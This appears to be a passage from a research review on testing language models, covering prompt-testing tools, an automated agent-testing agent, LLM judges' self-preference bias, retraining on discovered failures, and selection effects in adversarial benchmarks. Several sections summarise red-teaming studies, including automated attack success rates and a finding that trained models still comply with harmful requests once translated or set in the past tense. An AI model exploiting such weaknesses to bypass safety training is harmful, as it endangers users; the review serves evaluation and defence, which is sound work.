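Many developers now change a chatbot's behaviour by editing its prompt, the written instructions it receives before each user's message. An edit takes seconds, but checking its effects can take much longer. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026), one developer said their team could manage a human review only about once a month. Between reviews, developers tended to try a few messages and judge the replies by intuition.

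Lee and Kahng built a tool that makes each discovered failure part of a permanent test set. Suppose a bank's chatbot should answer only questions about money. The tool works like this:

1. A language model reads the chatbot's prompt and proposes messages that the prompt doesn't clearly cover, such as a question about managing a credit score while looking for a job.
2. The chatbot refuses because the question mentions jobs. The developer marks this as incorrect and gives a reason, either choosing one of two suggestions or writing a new one.
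3. The language model writes three similar messages, and the developer labels the chatbot's answers to see whether the reason applies to them too.
4. The language model suggests a change to the prompt, which the developer can edit or reject.
5. The chatbot answers every message in the test set again. A language model that has seen the developer's earlier labels judges the new answers, and the developer can overrule it.

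In the user study, 16 university students wrote prompts for moderating campus forum comments and restaurant reviews. They had up to ten minutes for each, once with the full tool and once with a version where they had to think of test messages and prompt changes themselves. With the full tool, their test sets averaged 14.2 messages rather than 7.9, and 51.9% rather than 26.7% of the messages they added exposed a failure.

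Participants then labelled 20 comments from real websites according to the policy they had in mind. Measured against these labels, the model's decisions had an F1 score of 0.69 with prompts written using the full tool and 0.56 with the other prompts. This is a better measure than a count of failures because it uses real comments and human labels. But the full tool also suggested reasons and wrote prompt changes, so the larger test sets may not have caused the improvement.

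In a simulation, Lee and Kahng replaced the developer with fixed rules for deciding which comments were acceptable, and found some evidence that the extra steps help. One round of revision raised accuracy from 40.3% to 50.2%, but only to 42.8% without the reasons and similar messages. Accuracy levelled off at about 59% over repeated rounds.

Some participants found the suggested messages too similar to each other. One also worried that users would stop thinking for themselves and leave the judging to the machine.

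### The Agent-Testing Agent

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as web search, to carry out a task in several steps. Testing an agent takes a whole conversation, which is slow for a person. Komoravolu and Mrini (2026), in *Agent-Testing Agent*, automated nearly all of this work.

Their tool reads the target agent's code, asks its developer questions, and searches for research and bug reports on similar systems. It uses this information to list likely weaknesses, and the developer can correct the list. For each weakness, it simulates a user with a personality and a goal, holds a conversation with the agent as that user, and grades the transcript. It uses the grade to make the next conversation harder or easier. Most steps run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

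Komoravolu and Mrini compared the tool with ten professional annotators on two agents, one that planned trips and one that wrote Wikipedia-style articles. Each annotator invented three users per agent, played them in conversations, scored the results and took notes. The tool used the same scoring instructions and generated three users for each weakness.

| | Travel planner | Article writer |
|---|---|---|
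| Kinds of weakness the annotators reported | 5 | 7 |
| Kinds of weakness the tool scored | 8 | 10 |
| Kinds in both lists | 3 | 6 |
| Only in the annotators' list | Tone; structure and formatting | Tone |
| Only in the tool's list | Ambiguous references; contradictory requests; nonsense input; unsafe requests; changes of topic | Contradictory requests; harmful content; overconfidence; drifting off topic |
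| Overall usefulness out of 5, annotators' average | 3.78 | 3.60 |
| Overall usefulness out of 5, tool's average | 3.36 | 3.80 |

The annotators' most common complaint about the travel planner, made by seven of the ten, was that it forgot or contradicted earlier parts of the conversation. Their most common complaint about the article writer, made by eight, was that it used sources poorly. The tool also tested for both problems, but it had no category for tone, which five annotators criticised in the travel planner and three in the article writer.

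Komoravolu and Mrini claim that the tool found more diverse and more severe failures than the annotators. The evidence for diversity is weaker than it appears in the table, because the tool's list includes everything it tested, whether or not the agent did badly. The travel planner scored between 8.2 and 8.9 out of 10 on four of the five kinds of test that only the tool ran. Its one low score was 5.8, for unsafe requests. The results for the article writer are more persuasive, because it scored 3.5 for contradictory requests and 5.6 for overconfidence.

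Severity is reported as average scores, with no count of serious failures. The tool rated the travel planner as less useful than the annotators did, and the article writer as more useful. The tool and the annotators also scored different conversations, so a low score could come from harder tests or stricter scoring.

The difference in speed is much clearer. A run took 20 to 30 minutes, while the annotators' round took ten days, including scheduling. Komoravolu and Mrini estimate that a run cost about $3 and the annotators $1,600, but the $1,600 covers both agents, so a run should be compared with $800. The $3 also doesn't follow from their other figures. A run would cost more than $65 at the prices they list per thousand tokens, or less than 20 cents if those prices were per million tokens, but the tool is far cheaper than the annotators either way.

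To see how much the preparation mattered, they ran the tool again without the code analysis and web search. It tested fewer kinds of weakness, and some scores changed greatly. The article-writing agent's score for remembering context rose from 4.3 to 8.5, although the agent was the same. A single score therefore depends as much on which conversations the tool happens to hold as on the agent.

### Who does what

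| Tool | Who proposes inputs | Who sets the expectation | Who judges the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaTest++ | Language model and tester | Tester | Tester |
| AART | Language model, from the developers' headings | Developers, through their safety policy | Not part of the method |
| Data-Prompt Co-Evolution | Language model, with additions by the developer | Developer | Developer at first, then a language model that the developer can overrule |
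| Agent-Testing Agent | Language model | Language model, guided by the developer's answers and scoring instructions | Language model |

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people look for failures in a shopping assistant, both with and without AI help. The AI tools suggested messages, flagged possible failures and drafted the report. With this help, the average success rate of participants' attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each person tried a wider range of approaches. But participants often accepted the flagged failures and draft reports with few changes, even though they had the final say on both. The suggested messages gave people new ideas but sometimes narrowed what they tried next.

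*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to break language models in 30 security challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, though people working by hand were sometimes faster on challenges that needed creativity. Only 5.2% of participants used automation, and because they chose to use it, their skill may explain some of the difference in success rates.

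### One model family in every role

When the same model, or related ones, proposes the tests, sets the expectations and judges the answers, its blind spots can affect all three steps. Suppose an AI travel agent wrongly tells a user that a visa is unnecessary. A model that makes the same mistake may not propose a test about visas. If a test covers them anyway, the judging model may accept the wrong answer, and the error will then be missing from the final report.

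Komoravolu and Mrini acknowledge this danger, and the missing category for tone may be an example of it. They still used the same model to create and grade each conversation because they found that the judge needed to know the test's purpose. A developer could give a different judge a written description of that purpose, but Komoravolu and Mrini don't report trying this.

In AdaTest++'s second task, GPT-3 proposed the questions and answered them. It got many of its own questions wrong, so a model can help to expose its own errors, although a person judged the answers in this task.

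Judges can also favour text from models in their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models in the same family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Comparing scores alone can exaggerate this bias, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore proposed comparing the judge's score with a separate estimate of each answer's quality.

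*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) used a similar check on medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Hiding which model had written the answer removed only about 8% of the bias, and giving judges written scoring criteria did not reduce it. Choosing a judge from another company is a more direct remedy, but it may not be enough. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier research in which judges favoured other models that behaved like them.

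### How often judges agree with people

Agreement is high when the judge checks whether an agent completed a concrete task. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge and human annotators agreed on the outcome of 97% of 100 phone-agent runs. In *iOSWorld* (2026), which also tested phone agents, kappa was at least 0.64 for each of four annotators. People also sometimes disagree with each other on such tasks. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on whether an agent had succeeded.

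A few studies compare the judge with people on the same material. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six people decide whether chatbot replies broke particular rules. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, compared with 88.9% agreement among the people themselves. *DialFork* (2026) also found that a judge's agreement with people on dialogues fell within the range of agreement between people, but that range was very wide because the sample was so small.

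Judges do worse when the question is less concrete. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), kappa between judges and people was 0.86 for whether an answer was accurate but 0.48 for whether a plan for checking the answer was sound. People also agreed less with each other about the plans.

A judge with high average agreement can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a chatbot fails 20 of 1,000 tests, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both good and bad answers. It flags 19 of the 20 failures but also 49 good answers, so only 28% of the flagged answers are real failures. A tool that uses the judge's scores to choose its next tests may then favor tests that the judge gets wrong over tests that the chatbot fails.

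A person can read the 68 flagged answers fairly quickly and discard the false alarms. Failures that the judge missed are harder to find, especially if the judge shares the chatbot's blind spots, because they are among the 932 answers it passed. To estimate how many it missed, the tester also has to read a random sample of those 932 answers.

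## Training a model on the failures that testers found

Once a person confirms that a failure is real, developers can add it to the model's training data, as Dinan and colleagues did with offensive messages. Later experiments gave conflicting results on how much this training helps and whether it makes the model worse elsewhere.

### AdaTest's Debugging Loop

AdaTest's outer cycle, the Debugging Loop, alternates between repairing the model and testing it again. Ribeiro and Lundberg repaired the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. They mixed the tests with an equal amount of the original training data, because a model that trains only on new examples tends to lose what it learned earlier.

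The model needs testing again because a few dozen corrections can teach it the wrong rule. Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tuned a RoBERTa sentiment model on the Sensitive tree, which contains harmless statements such as "I am an undocumented new hire". The model stopped labelling these statements negative, but it also labelled "I oppose the Muslim ban" and "I am against all deportations" neutral. None of the immigration tests in its training data had been negative, so it had apparently learned to treat the subject as a sign of neutral sentiment, an annotation artifact the tester had created by accident. In the next round, AdaTest's suggestions exposed the new failures, the tester added them as negative examples, and further fine-tuning produced a model that handled both kinds of sentence.

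A repair can also be too narrow. A model might pass every saved test about immigration and still mislabel "I have a work visa". Rerunning the old tests would not expose either problem, because the model has now trained on them. Ribeiro and Lundberg accept losing the old tests because a tester can quickly make new ones with AdaTest. Replacing a CheckList suite would take much more work.

### Repairing six topics per task

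Ribeiro and Lundberg tested whether repairs broke anything else in two RoBERTa-Large models, one fine-tuned for sentiment analysis and the other for judging whether two questions are duplicates. They used CheckList's published tests and counted a topic as failed if the model got more than 20% of its test cases wrong. Before the repairs, the duplicate-question model failed 22 of 53 topics and the sentiment model failed 11 of 39.

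For each task, they chose six topics with high failure rates and prepared two kinds of repair data. The CheckList data had 50 examples per topic. For the AdaTest data, they started with five examples per topic and repeated the Debugging Loop until new failures became hard to find. This took an average of 2.8 rounds and 42 tests per topic for duplicate question detection, and 3.8 rounds and 56 tests for sentiment analysis.

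Training on the AdaTest data usually fixed the topics it covered and several others without breaking any, while training on the CheckList data often broke other topics. CheckList's repetitive templates may be part of the reason, but AdaTest's later rounds also seem to matter, since models trained only on the first round of its more varied tests also tended to break other topics.

In one topic, the model had to learn that "How do I become more patient" and "How do I become less irritable" are duplicate questions. After training on such pairs, it also treated questions about becoming more of one thing and more of its opposite as duplicates, and even matched "more British" with "less American". CheckList had no tests for these exact mistakes, but an AdaTest user found and corrected them in the next round.

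| Accuracy on | Before repair | After CheckList data | After AdaTest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, ordinary validation set | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| PAWS | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment, ordinary validation set | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| DynaSent, round 1 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

PAWS consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Training on the AdaTest data raised accuracy on it by 9.4 points, while training on the CheckList data lowered it by 11.5. Even with the AdaTest data, the model was still poor at telling such pairs apart, scoring only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Both repairs also slightly lowered accuracy on the ordinary validation sets. The 0.8-point drop on duplicate questions after AdaTest was statistically significant, but the one-point drop on sentiment was not significant.

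Ribeiro and Lundberg found that about 250 AdaTest tests repaired the duplicate-question model better than thousands of labelled examples from Polyjuice, a program that makes small changes to existing sentences. Fine-tuning on the Polyjuice examples fixed two topics, broke one and lowered PAWS accuracy to 37.8. Fine-tuning on the AdaTest tests fixed 11 topics and broke none. However, the researchers prepared the AdaTest data themselves and judged when to stop. A less experienced tester might stop before finding a shortcut that the repair had introduced.

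### Detecting tasks in emails

A team at a large software company also tried the Debugging Loop, on a model it was building to detect sentences in emails and meeting notes that describe a task, such as "I will run the experiment tomorrow". The team had already used CheckList to look for failures and GPT-3 to write training examples to correct them.

After a five-minute demonstration, two team members used AdaTest for an hour. They found failures they had never considered, such as errors on tasks that follow a clause beginning with "while". They also found failures they thought they had fixed, including false alarms on sentences like "John will wait for the decision". One of them then spent about three hours on the Debugging Loop. Training the model to label "the experiment will be run next week" as a task made it wrongly label "the event will be attended by the dean" as one too, and the next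 round corrected this error.

Ribeiro and Lundberg labelled two new datasets from sources the team had not used for training. On one, the model's F1 score, which balances missed tasks against false alarms, was 51.4 originally, 65.6 after training on the team's GPT-3 examples and 77.3 after training on the AdaTest tests. On the other, the scores were 54.4, 66.0 and 76.5.

Both sets of repair data came from GPT-3, so the difference can't be due to a better text generator. The improvement could have come from choosing examples by the target model's mistakes, from testing the model again after each repair, or from both. The team also knew more about its model by the time it tried AdaTest, which may have helped. The team concluded that its earlier GPT-3 data had almost certainly introduced unnoticed shortcuts.

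### Replacing ordinary examples with ANLI

A tester using AdaTest can correct a bad fix within hours. When a crowd writes thousands of examples before the next model is ready, problems can't be corrected as quickly, so the quality of the whole collection matters more.

Adding ANLI to a model's training data makes the dataset larger as well as more adversarial. To separate the two effects, Nie and colleagues trained two RoBERTa models on the same number of examples. One was trained on all of SNLI and MNLI, about 943,000 ordinary examples. For the other, they replaced about a sixth of those with ANLI's 163,000 training examples.

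| Accuracy on | Ordinary examples only | ANLI in place of a sixth |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 48.0 | 73.3 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 24.8 | 42.4 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 31.1 | 40.5 |
| SNLI | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| MNLI, two test sets | 90.8 and 90.6 | 90.8 and 90.7 |

The substitution greatly improved the scores on ANLI and barely changed the others. Nie and colleagues count the results on SNLI and MNLI as improvements, but differences of 0.1 point show only that the substitution did no harm. It did no harm because most of the training data was still ordinary. When they trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone, it scored 83.5 on SNLI and 86.3 on the first MNLI test set, compared with 92.6 and 90.8 for a model trained on SNLI and MNLI.

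Examples from one round also gave limited help with the next. When Nie and colleagues added the first two rounds to BERT's training data, its score on round 3, where it was not the target model, rose only from 28.8 to 33.4. Adding the third round raised the score to 46.1.

Training on ANLI did improve accuracy on some inputs from outside the dataset. Nie and colleagues compared RoBERTa models trained with and without ANLI on an outside set of "stress tests", each aimed at one kind of inference. Accuracy on numerical reasoning rose from 62.1 to 80.6, and accuracy on the two sets about antonyms rose by four to five points. Accuracy on negation and word overlap hardly changed, although the researchers list both among the areas where ANLI seemed particularly useful. ANLI's writers often wrote about numbers, so the model seems to have improved most where ANLI had the most examples.

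### Adversarial questions alone and in a mixture

*Beat the AI* provides a similar comparison for question answering. Bartolo and colleagues trained models on 10,000 questions of each kind and took the ordinary ones from the same passages as the adversarial ones. These are RoBERTa's F1 scores:

| Training data | Tested on SQuAD | Tested on NaturalQuestions | Tested on questions written against RoBERTa |
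|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions | 82.8 | 62.8 | 22.1 |
| 10,000 written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 39.9 |
| 10,000 written against BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 41.0 |
| All 87,599 SQuAD questions | 86.3 | not reported | 26.7 |
| All SQuAD questions and those written against RoBERTa | 86.5 | not reported | 45.9 |

RoBERTa scored between 2.8 and 10.7 points lower on SQuAD when trained only on adversarial questions, and the drop was larger when the questions had been written against a stronger model. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that questions written against a stronger model are less like ordinary ones. Another possible explanation they consider is that RoBERTa can't learn much from questions designed to make it fail, and that a better model might learn more.

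Results from BiDAF, the weakest of the three models, support the idea that some models can't learn from adversarial questions. BiDAF scored 54.3 on SQuAD after training on 10,000 ordinary questions but only about 20 after training on any of the adversarial sets, and it didn't improve on the questions written to fool it.

The loss varied across ordinary test sets. On NaturalQuestions, another dataset collected without a target model, RoBERTa did better after training on questions written against BiDAF than after training on SQuAD. When the training data combined adversarial questions with all the SQuAD questions, RoBERTa kept its SQuAD score and gained 19.2 points on the questions written against it.

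Adversarial questions written against BiDAF also remained useful for training RoBERTa, a stronger model. They improved its performance on questions that were hard for it almost as much as questions written against RoBERTa itself did.

### A randomised comparison

The mixture experiment does not show whether another 10,000 ordinary questions would have worked just as well. Kaushik and colleagues tested this for question answering by randomly assigning crowdworkers to three groups. One group tried to fool a BERT model, another an ELECTRA model, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three groups saw the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and workers wrote five questions for each passage they received. Everyone earned $0.75 per task, and workers facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than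 150,000 questions.

For each passage where at least one question had fooled the target model, the researchers selected equal numbers of questions for three training sets:

- questions that had fooled the model
- questions chosen at random from everything the adversarial group had written about the passage
- questions from the group that had no model.

Each of the sets based on BERT contained about 11,300 training questions. The researchers trained several models on these sets and tested the models on the questions from *Beat the AI* and on 12 datasets from other sources.

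Models usually did better on the *Beat the AI* questions after training on adversarial data. On the questions written against RoBERTa, RoBERTa gave the exact answer 21.9% of the time after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. For the other datasets, ordinary questions were usually the better training data. BERT did significantly better with them on nine of the 12 datasets, and by more than ten points on six of those nine. On a set of biomedical questions, BERT gave the exact answer 35.1% of the time after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled a model. DROP was an exception for RoBERTa, which did better there after adversarial training, but DROP's questions had also been collected against a live model.

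Kaushik and colleagues then mixed each new set with the 23,100 questions they had originally trained BERT on. The table gives the percentage of exact answers on held-out questions like the original 23,100 and on SQuAD, which none of the training questions came from.

| Training data | BERT, original source | BERT, SQuAD | RoBERTa, original source | RoBERTa, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions only | 73.3 | 32.5 | 73.5 | 61.9 |
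| With model-fooling questions | 72.2 | 47.6 | 72.6 | 58.2 |
| With random questions from the adversarial group | 72.5 | 53.4 | 72.8 | 65.3 |
| With ordinary questions | 72.1 | 57.0 | 73.0 | 66.6 |

All the mixtures did about equally well on the original source, which is consistent with *Beat the AI*. They differed on SQuAD, where adding ordinary questions helped both models most. Adding questions that fooled a model helped BERT less, and RoBERTa did worse with them than with no added questions. Mixing in adversarial questions can therefore preserve performance on the kind of question a model already handles well, even when they are not the best addition for other sources.

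The random selection also did better than the questions that had fooled BERT. One likely reason is that selecting only questions that fool the model distorts the range of questions. In samples of 1,130 questions, there were 148 "when" questions in the ordinary set, 103 in the random set and only 50 in the model-fooling set. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that workers learned to avoid asking about dates because BERT was good at them. A model trained on the model-fooling set therefore has few examples of a common kind of question.

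Wrong labels may be another reason. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions, and a question with a wrong answer is more likely to count as fooling the model. The model-fooling set may therefore contain more wrong answers than the other two sets, though the researchers did not measure this.

### Twenty rounds

Kaushik and colleagues collected a single round of data. Wallace and colleagues tested whether further rounds would change the result, using examples from their 20-round natural language inference experiment. They compared models trained on examples that workers wrote without a model, examples written to fool a fixed model, and examples written to fool a regularly retrained one.

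The researchers needed a test set that did not favour any group. Three of them and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 examples about the same ten paragraphs without using a model, and the team removed 21 that crowdworkers found unclear. People were right on 93.2% of the rest.

For the first four rounds, training on the examples written without a model gave the best results. Those results then levelled off, while the adversarial data continued to help. After 20 rounds, the model trained on examples written against the retrained target reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on examples written without a model, which implies about 79% accuracy for that model. It also beat the model trained on examples written against the unchanging target, so retraining the target between rounds also helped.

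Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, which no worker had tried to fool, on each group's data. Its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with the ordinary examples, 84.6% with those written to fool the unchanging model and 85.8% with those written to fool the retrained one. The adversarial examples had a smaller advantage over ordinary ones than they did for RoBERTa, so part of the original gain was probably specific to RoBERTa.

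On two other datasets, MNLI and HANS (which is designed to detect models that rely on words shared by the two sentences), all three final models did about as well as the starting model. The experiment is good evidence that many rounds can cover ten paragraphs more thoroughly, but it doesn't show that the model improved at inference in general.

### Adversarial questions written by a model

Each of Wallace and colleagues' adversarial examples cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Having a model imitate the human writers is a cheaper way to get more. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), by Bartolo and others, describes a system that does this with the questions from *Beat the AI*.

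One model picks phrases in a Wikipedia passage that could be answers. A second model, trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions and the human-written adversarial ones, writes a question for each phrase. Six question-answering models then try to answer each question. If at least five give the intended answer, the question stays as it is. If at least two of the six agree on another answer, that answer replaces the intended one. The system discards questions on which no two models agree.

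The researchers trained RoBERTa on 314,811 of these questions and then on the human-written SQuAD and adversarial questions. Compared with training on the human-written questions alone, this raised F1 from 73.9 to 76.0 on the questions written against BiDAF, from 64.8 to 68.3 on those written against BERT, and from 53.1 to 58.0 on those written against RoBERTa. Adding another 1.5 million synthetic questions made little difference on these tests. The synthetic data also improved performance on nine of the 12 outside datasets that Kaushik and colleagues had used.

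The human writers' work was still necessary. When the question-writing model had learned only from SQuAD, models trained on its questions did worse on all four test sets. Even with the best filtering, a model trained only on synthetic questions scored 58.7 on the test questions written against BERT, compared with 65.3 for one trained on human-written questions.

The team also had people test four finished models. Workers on Dynabench received one model at random, without knowing which, and earned a bonus for each confirmed error. The researchers calculated the validated model error rate (vMER) for each worker and averaged the rates, so that a few prolific workers could not dominate the result.

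| RoBERTa's training data | Average vMER |
|---|---|
| SQuAD | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and human-written adversarial questions | 17.6% |
| The same, after 314,811 synthetic questions | 8.8% |
| The same, after a further 1.5 million synthetic questions | 12.3% |

The synthetic questions halved the rate at which workers could fool the model. This is stronger evidence than the gain on existing test sets, because the workers could look for new weaknesses. The extra 1.5 million questions seem to have made the model easier to fool, though this had not shown up in its scores on the fixed adversarial sets. Part of the difference could also be due to which workers happened to get which model.

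### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the teams' different baselines. Bartolo and colleagues compared their mixtures with SQuAD alone, so any useful extra questions could have raised the score. Kaushik and colleagues compared adversarial questions with the same number of new ordinary ones, which is a harder standard. In their experiment, adding model-fooling questions raised BERT's SQuAD score by 15 points, which would have looked like a success without the comparison to ordinary questions.

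Results depend just as much on the test set. Adversarial training data helps most on other adversarial examples. It also helped on Wallace and colleagues' independent test when that test used the same paragraphs as the training data. Results on new sources range from large losses in Kaushik and colleagues' study to gains from synthetic questions.

The amount of data and the number of rounds explain part of the remaining difference. Kaushik and colleagues' BERT sets had about three training questions per passage, all from one round. Wallace and colleagues had nearly 700 examples per paragraph from 20 rounds, and in their experiment ordinary data was also better through the fourth round. They suggest that a small set of varied, difficult examples is hard to learn from, while a large one covers enough cases to be useful. Ribeiro and Lundberg saw a similar pattern with only a few dozen tests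 per topic. The first rounds of repair often lowered overall performance or left it unchanged, and cases added in later rounds corrected the model's new shortcuts.

The teams also trained on different examples. Wallace and colleagues used every example that passed their checks, including attempts that had not fooled the model, and at least three other workers had labelled each one. Kaushik and colleagues got their worst results when they trained only on attempts that had fooled the model, most of which nobody else had checked. A developer training a model on its failures would therefore do well to confirm the labels and include similar inputs that the model already handles correctly.

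### Large language models

These experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and mostly concern models that choose a label or copy an answer from a passage. It is uncertain how far their figures apply to chatbots, which write free text and are trained on far more data. Several recent studies train language models on difficult inputs, but software generates those inputs, so the studies don't test whether failures found by people make better training data than ordinary examples.

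They do describe problems like those in the earlier work. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that small, fixed sets of harmful requests cover too little of what people might write, so a trained model can still comply when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that a model may learn to open with a standard refusal without learning to correct itself once it has started a harmful answer. The sentiment model that learned to call every remark about immigration neutral had a similar fault, and ordinary tests can miss both for the same reason.

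Repeated rounds can still help. *LoopTool* (2025) revises the training data between rounds to suit the current model. A second round improved software tool use by 0.7 points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and by 1.8 points for one with 8 billion. The larger model gained more from the revised data, much as BERT and RoBERTa learned from adversarial questions that BiDAF could not learn from.

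## What a score on model-fooling examples measures

Researchers also use model-fooling examples to compare models, but this can rank the models in the wrong order. The test set contains only examples that one particular model got wrong, so that model scores zero, while every other model has a chance of getting some right.

### The selection effect

Suppose models A and B each miss 100 of 1,000 questions, including 50 that both miss. Both models score 90%. If the organisers keep only the 100 questions that A missed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. If they keep only the questions that B missed, the scores are reversed.

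A worse model can also score higher than a better one. Model C misses 200 of the 1,000 questions, twice as many as B. But C has a different design and makes different mistakes, so it misses only 40 of A's 100 and scores 60%, above B. The table gives the scores for other ways of choosing the questions, assuming that C also misses 40 of B's 100 and that all three models miss the same 20.

| Questions in the test set | A | B | C |
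|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| The 100 that A missed | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| The 150 that A or B missed | 33% | 33% | 60% |
| The 100 that A missed and a random 100 that it got right | 50% | 72% | 71% |

Using A and B together as the target makes their scores equal again, but C stays ahead because nobody chose questions because C got them wrong. An ensemble is therefore fair to its own members, but it is fair to other models only if its members are varied enough to miss most of what those models miss. Organisers can also pick a target that won't appear in the ranking, so that no ranked model starts at zero. Even then, a model that resembles the target will share more of its errors than other models will.

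Keeping the unsuccessful attempts, as in the last row, narrows the gap between A and B and puts B just ahead of C. If the organisers also record that A failed on one question in ten, they can weight the successful and unsuccessful halves in that proportion, which returns all three models to their original scores. This works less well in live testing, because people write each attempt after seeing A's earlier answers, so even the attempts that fail to fool A are aimed at A.

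DynaSent provided a real case, in which an older sentiment model outscored the newer one that the writers had targeted. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a more recent case, an attempt to remove legal multiple-choice questions that a model could answer from the options alone, with the question hidden. The researchers filtered until Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 got only 20.4% of the remaining items right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 51.5% of the same items right from the options alone. The options still contained substantial clues to the answers, which Haiku's score no longer reflected.

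Selecting test questions by score doesn't always change how models rank. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), software generated questions and kept those that scored high enough at bringing out bias. When the researchers raised or lowered the required score, the models stayed in almost the same order. However, this check didn't vary which model the questions targeted.

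### Filtering with 18 different targets

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of target model matters. Paying people to write examples against many models is expensive, so they mostly used software to filter existing test sets: SNLI, MNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions that require common sense.

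The filtering method, AFLite, uses a target model partly trained on the task to convert each example into a list of numbers. It then trains 64 simple classifiers on these numbers, each with a different random sample of the training data. It removes every test example that at least three-quarters of the classifiers get right, then repeats the process until there is little left to remove. Phang and colleagues did this with 18 target models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and ran fully trained copies of all 18 on every filtered test.

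Filtering with stronger targets generally made the test harder for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest version of DeBERTa (guessing would score about 33%). The models' ranking also changed with the target. Models typically dropped several places on the test filtered with their own pretrained version, except the weakest, which already ranked at or near the bottom. No model moved up on the test filtered with its own version.

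Some of this reordering is noise. When nearly all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few examples can change a model's rank. But noise should raise a model's rank about as often as it lowers it, so it doesn't explain why models so consistently did worse on the tests they were used to filter.

Filtering also selected examples that people disagreed about. Average agreement among MNLI's annotators was 88.5% on the full test set and 73.2% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest model. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest that filtering with a varied group of models might be fairer to each model being tested, but this would not solve the problem, because filtering with any of the models they tried left examples with low agreement.

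Their evidence on examples written by people is more limited. On the second and third rounds of ANLI, most models did no better than guessing, but RoBERTa, the target in those rounds, did markedly worse than guessing. The questions from *Beat the AI* gave broadly similar results. The examples were harder for all the models, and stronger models still tended to do better. The 18 models included only two that people had written examples against, so this part of the study can't establish how much being the target usually lowers a model's score. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the target's score to judge how hard a dataset is.

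### Bowman and Dahl's objection

A test could be equally hard for every model and still measure the wrong thing. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, use "adversarial filtering" for any method that keeps examples because a model fails on them, including Dynabench's. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A benchmark is useful only if a clearly higher score is strong evidence that a model is better at the task.
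2. The examples must therefore cover the full range of language and skills that the task requires.
3. Adversarial filtering chooses examples by whether a model fails on them, which does not ensure that they cover this range.
4. It can even remove a necessary skill from the test, if the target model already has that skill.
5. A set of examples that current models get wrong is therefore not necessarily a valid test of the task.

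Kaushik and colleagues' study illustrates the fourth step, because relatively few of the questions that fooled BERT were "when" questions. A new model that was bad at dates would lose few points on a test made up of those questions.

Bowman and Dahl add that this gives researchers a bad incentive. A team can beat the target's score with a model that makes fewer mistakes or one that just makes different mistakes, like model C. For example, the team could avoid training on any text that the target learned from, which would reduce the overlap between the two models' mistakes but leave the new model "different without being better".

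The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how much coverage a particular project loses, because that depends on how people collect the examples. Wallace and colleagues, for example, found that examples written against a regularly retrained model were more varied than ordinary ones. Bowman and Dahl acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourced test sets also fail the second step because they contain too many repetitive, easy cases.

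Bowman and Dahl would rather improve fixed test sets. They want a test set to cover the task, have reliable labels, be large enough to detect real differences, and discourage socially biased models. The size required is a serious obstacle once models are good. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% accuracy takes about a hundred times as many examples as detecting one from 80% to 81%, although both remove 5% of the errors. By their optimistic estimate, 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

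They do see a use for adversarial testing in occasional competitions, alongside an ordinary benchmark. Organisers would compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each model. Every model would face examples written against it, which would remove the advantage that B and C had over A. Bartolo and colleagues did something similar when they randomly assigned Dynabench workers to one of four question-answering models.

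### The Dynabench authors' answer

Kiela and colleagues published their Dynabench paper in the same month. They don't cite Bowman and Dahl, but they answer several of the same objections. Their main defence is that worst-case performance matters more than average performance when people depend on a system. A model that handles typical messages well may still be unsafe in a critical service if an unusual message makes it fail badly.

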